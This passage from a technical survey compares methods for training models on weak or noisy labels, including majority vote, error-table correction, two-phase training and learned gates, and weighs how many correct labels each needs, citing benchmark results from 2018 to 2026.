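*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22 datasets with imperfect labels, most of them from hand-written rules, and compared more than 120 variants of methods for learning from them. No method won consistently. For classification, majority vote was on average one of the two best ways to combine the labels. For tagging names and other phrases in text, the best method on average also used the text itself. The language model BERT reached an F1 score of 66.50 when trained on that method's labels, compared with 65.62 on majority-vote labels and 84.36 on correct labels. The more elaborate methods outperformed simpler ones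 when the researchers generated rules that were correlated or that were more accurate on some clusters of inputs than on others.

Two years later, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined how much such methods depend on correct labels in *Weaker Than You Think*. They tested five methods on eight of the datasets, which covered news topics, sentiment, question types, relations between entities, and names in text. All five used the language model RoBERTa. They were plain fine-tuning on the cheap labels, Ren and colleagues' learned weights, a method that learns to correct labels, and two forms of self-training. Earlier studies had supposedly used only cheap labels to train such methods, but had chosen settings and when to stop training using validation sets of 178 to 12,000 correct labels.

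When Zhu and colleagues replaced the correct validation labels with weak ones, the methods barely beat the weak labels themselves and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

Next, they trained RoBERTa directly on the correct labels. With the full validation sets, this beat every other method in almost all cases. With fewer than 5 correct labels per class, the self-training method COSINE was still better. With 10 per class, direct training beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks, and 10 to 20 per class were often enough to beat it at classifying relations. For recognizing names in text, direct training needed 50 correctly labelled sentences to beat COSINE on one dataset and 400 on the other, where COSINE had about 115,000 weakly labelled sentences.

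The strongest alternative to a gate trains in two phases, first on all the advice as it stands and then on the correct labels. Even with only five correct labels per class, this matched or beat COSINE and Ren and colleagues' method after both were given the same second phase. Ren and colleagues' method gained less from that phase and got worse on two datasets, perhaps because it had already used the correct labels to set its weights. With 50 correct labels per class, adding the advice to the correct labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

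The second phase worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the advice, and much worse when more than 70% agreed with it. In a random trusted set drawn from the thousand items, 82% of the labels would agree with the advice. Choosing trusted examples where the advisor is likely to be wrong therefore helps ordinary training as well as gates.

### Harder tasks

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results depend on easy tasks. It measures the crossover point, the number of correct labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with methods that also use advice. The crossover was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 on two new ones, one with 77 kinds of banking query and the other with 31 categories of product. Better rules also raised the crossover. For relations between chemicals and proteins,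 rewriting some of the rules with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience moved it from about 800 labels to 1,600, measured by F1.

The table gives test accuracy on the chemical task with the new rules. The last two columns use the two-phase method, with different ways of combining the rules' votes in the first phase:

| Correct labels | Correct labels only | Majority vote first | Dawid and Skene's method first |
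|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

With 100 correct labels, the advice adds 12 points, but estimating how far to trust each rule gives no improvement over a majority vote. Two more elaborate training methods, including COSINE, also did not consistently beat the vote. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for using the rules' labels than for weighting them. Its count of correct labels also omits the 250 labelled examples that people looked at before writing rules for the product task.

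### One error table for the advisor

An error table records how often the advisor gives each label when each class is correct. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate and use it in a method called gold loss correction:

1. Train a network on the advice, so that it predicts the advisor's label for any input.
2. Run this network on the trusted examples. For each correct class $i$, average its predicted probabilities. The average for label $j$ is the table entry $C_{ij}$.
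3. Train a new learner. On advised examples, convert its probabilities $s$ into a prediction of the advice, $C^{\top}s$, and compute the loss on that. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

Suppose the advisor marks 70% of spam as spam and 10% of other email as spam. If the learner gives an email a 90% chance of being spam, the predicted chance that the advisor marks it as spam is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the advisor marks it as not spam, the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.0. Treating the advisor's label as correct would give a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Because the advisor's rates account for the spam it misses, training pushes the learner less to change a correct answer.

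Hendrycks and colleagues compared this with Ren and colleagues' learned weights on small images, using trusted sets of 5%, 10% and 25%. The table gives the error in percent, averaged over noise levels from none to 100%:

| Dataset | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Learned weights | Error table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 54.4 | 70.0 | 30.2 |

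This gap is partly due to the test. In half of the settings, every mislabeled example in a class got the same wrong label. Once more than half of a class is mislabeled this way, an error table can reverse the change, whereas positive weights can only emphasize the few labels that are still right. The learned weights also did worse as the trusted set grew, which suggests poor tuning. In Shu and colleagues' experiments with swapped labels, the error table (there called GLC) also beat the same weighting method, but by much less.

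Using a single table means assuming that the advisor errs at the same rates on every input of a class. If errors on the thousand items are equally common for both labels, the table puts the advice at 82% right everywhere. A learner that gives the correct label a probability of $p$ then predicts that the advisor will give that label with probability $0.18 + 0.64p$. On kind B the advisor gives the correct label 30% of the time, so the best fit is $p = 0.19$. Without correction it would be 0.30, so the table makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. A separate table for B would give $p = 1$, but someone would have to know about B to make it.

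Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a case closer to a real advisor, using labels from a weak network that was right on only 40% of CIFAR-10 images. The table lowered the error from 27.1% to 21.9% when 5% of the labels were trusted, and from 28.3% to 26.9% when 1% were.

### Weak-to-strong training on a budget

In 2024, EleutherAI looked for improvements that need no correct labels, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the advisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the learner. Plain training beat the advisor on each of 21 language datasets. EleutherAI also tried dropping the 10% of labels that most contradicted a probe of the learner's activations, replacing the advice with the probe's own predictions, retraining a fresh learner on the first one's answers, and leaving out examples on which the learner was already confident.

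None of these methods consistently beat plain training, and the probes often did much worse. The confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but its average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Because results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concluded that checking whether a method works on a given task requires a validation set with reliable labels.

If some correct labels are necessary anyway, the next decision is how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak label at 10 cents, then searched for the best split. They used the same two models and the two-phase method on yes-or-no tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent:

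| Budget | Two-phase training | Share of its labels that are weak | With confidence loss | Correct labels bought where learner is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70 | 100% | 69 | 70 |
| $257 | 77 | 90% | 76 | 79 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% | 82 | 82 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0% | 86 | 87 |

At $257, nine in ten labels are weak, but about half of the money goes on correct ones. The confidence loss never helped. Choosing which correct labels to buy gained 2 points at one budget, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The prices exclude the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the advisor, so the results apply best when an advisor already exists.

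A more capable learner may need very little advice. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on the MMLU exam questions after fine-tuning on ten correct labels, the fewest OpenAI's service allowed. The weak labels for those questions were 70% accurate.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Advisors have also become better and cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost about 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, the price of about 340 human labels.

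*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapted hate-speech classifiers to new datasets with 200 human labels each time. Average AUROC was 0.765 with the human labels alone and 0.865 when confident labels from a Llama 3 model were added. Llama was wrong on 19.1% of the items chosen for human labeling at random, compared with 27.3% of those chosen by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels. They trained language models on human or model-generated preferences between pairs of responses. Synthetic data did well with as little as $200 to $400. For helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and for summaries it never did. One widely used set of human preferences was clearly worse than another, so labels don't qualify as a trusted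 set just because they come from people.

These results favour adding a good model's labels, with at most a confidence cutoff, but provide little evidence about learned weights. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments come closer to testing them. With the same number of training examples, their gate beat correct labels in 8 of 12 combinations of learner and training-set size, including all those with 1,000 or 5,000 examples. But the training-set sizes exclude the tens of thousands of correct labels used to train the gate.

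### How evaluations flatter gates

Random synthetic errors are the easiest kind to handle. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with random errors, using an error table estimated without trusted labels gave an average error of 9.1%, compared with 9.0% when 5% of the labels were trusted. When the errors in each class all went to one other class, the average error was 38.6% without trusted labels and 6.6% with them. *AlleNoise* (2024) compared synthetic and real errors on one text dataset, where established methods were very effective against the synthetic errors but failed to reduce the harm from the real ones. To make such tests more realistic, *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) proposes generating artificial errors that depend on the input, as human errors do.

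Correct labels can also affect results through tuning. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most studies report either the best test accuracy during training or the average over the last few passes over the training data. Choosing a model by its best test accuracy requires correct test labels, which a user wouldn't have. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), the only validation set available in practice is usually a noisy one.

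Studies disagree on whether a noisy validation set is good enough. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) argues that accuracy on noisy labels reliably shows when to stop training, while Zhu and colleagues found such labels useless for choosing models. The type of error could explain the difference. If most labels are right and the errors are random, the best learner still agrees with the advice most often. But on the thousand items, a perfect learner agrees with the advice 820 times, while a learner that gets all of A right and all of B wrong agrees 900 times, so noisy validation would favor the worse learner. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024), using noisy labels to choose among existing models lowered accuracy by between 0.96 and 15.93 points across 18 collections of models.

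Average accuracy can hide a learner's failure on one group of examples. One dataset in *Stronger Than You Think* contains sentences from online terms of service, over 90% of which belong to one of nine classes. A model that always chose that class would be more than 90% accurate, but its F1 score averaged over classes would be about 0.11. A model trained on 12 correct labels scored 0.109, so it had probably learned little more than to choose the most common class. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) reports accuracy separately for easy and hard examples. In its synthetic tests, adding more purely easy examples did not improve accuracy on the purely hard ones.

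A gate that detects errors well may barely improve the learner's accuracy. *LiLAW* (2025) tested learned weights on a version of CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomly corrupted. Ordinary training reached about 73.9% accuracy, and training on only the correct half, which is what a perfect hard gate would keep, reached 74.3%. The learned weights did slightly better, at 75.2%, and did equally well whether or not their validation labels were correct.

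### When a gate repays its trusted labels

A learned gate is most likely to beat simpler uses of the same correct labels when the advisor's errors vary within a class and some signal reveals where they occur. If the errors are random, the gate has little to detect. If they depend only on the class, a table of the advisor's errors by class needs fewer labels than a gate does. The learner also needs a better source to learn from on inputs where the gate rejects the advice.

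The trusted labels must also be more useful for judging advice than for teaching the task. This is most likely when there are too few to train on. On easy tasks that means fewer than about ten per class, but on tasks that have many classes or need specialist knowledge, advice can still help when there are more than 1,000 labels. The gate may need many labels too, but it can be reused. If a gate trained on 10,000 marked answers works on ten datasets, it uses 1,000 per dataset. A gate is much easier to justify in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can mark the advisor's answers without human labels.

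Confirming a small gain also takes correct labels. Suppose a gated learner and a two-phase learner are tested on the same items, and on 10% of them only one learner is right. With 500 test labels, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about 1.4 points. Detecting a 2-point gain with reasonable confidence takes about 1,000 labels. By comparison, going from 803 to 1,607 correct labels on the chemical task raised the two-phase learner's accuracy by about 4 points.
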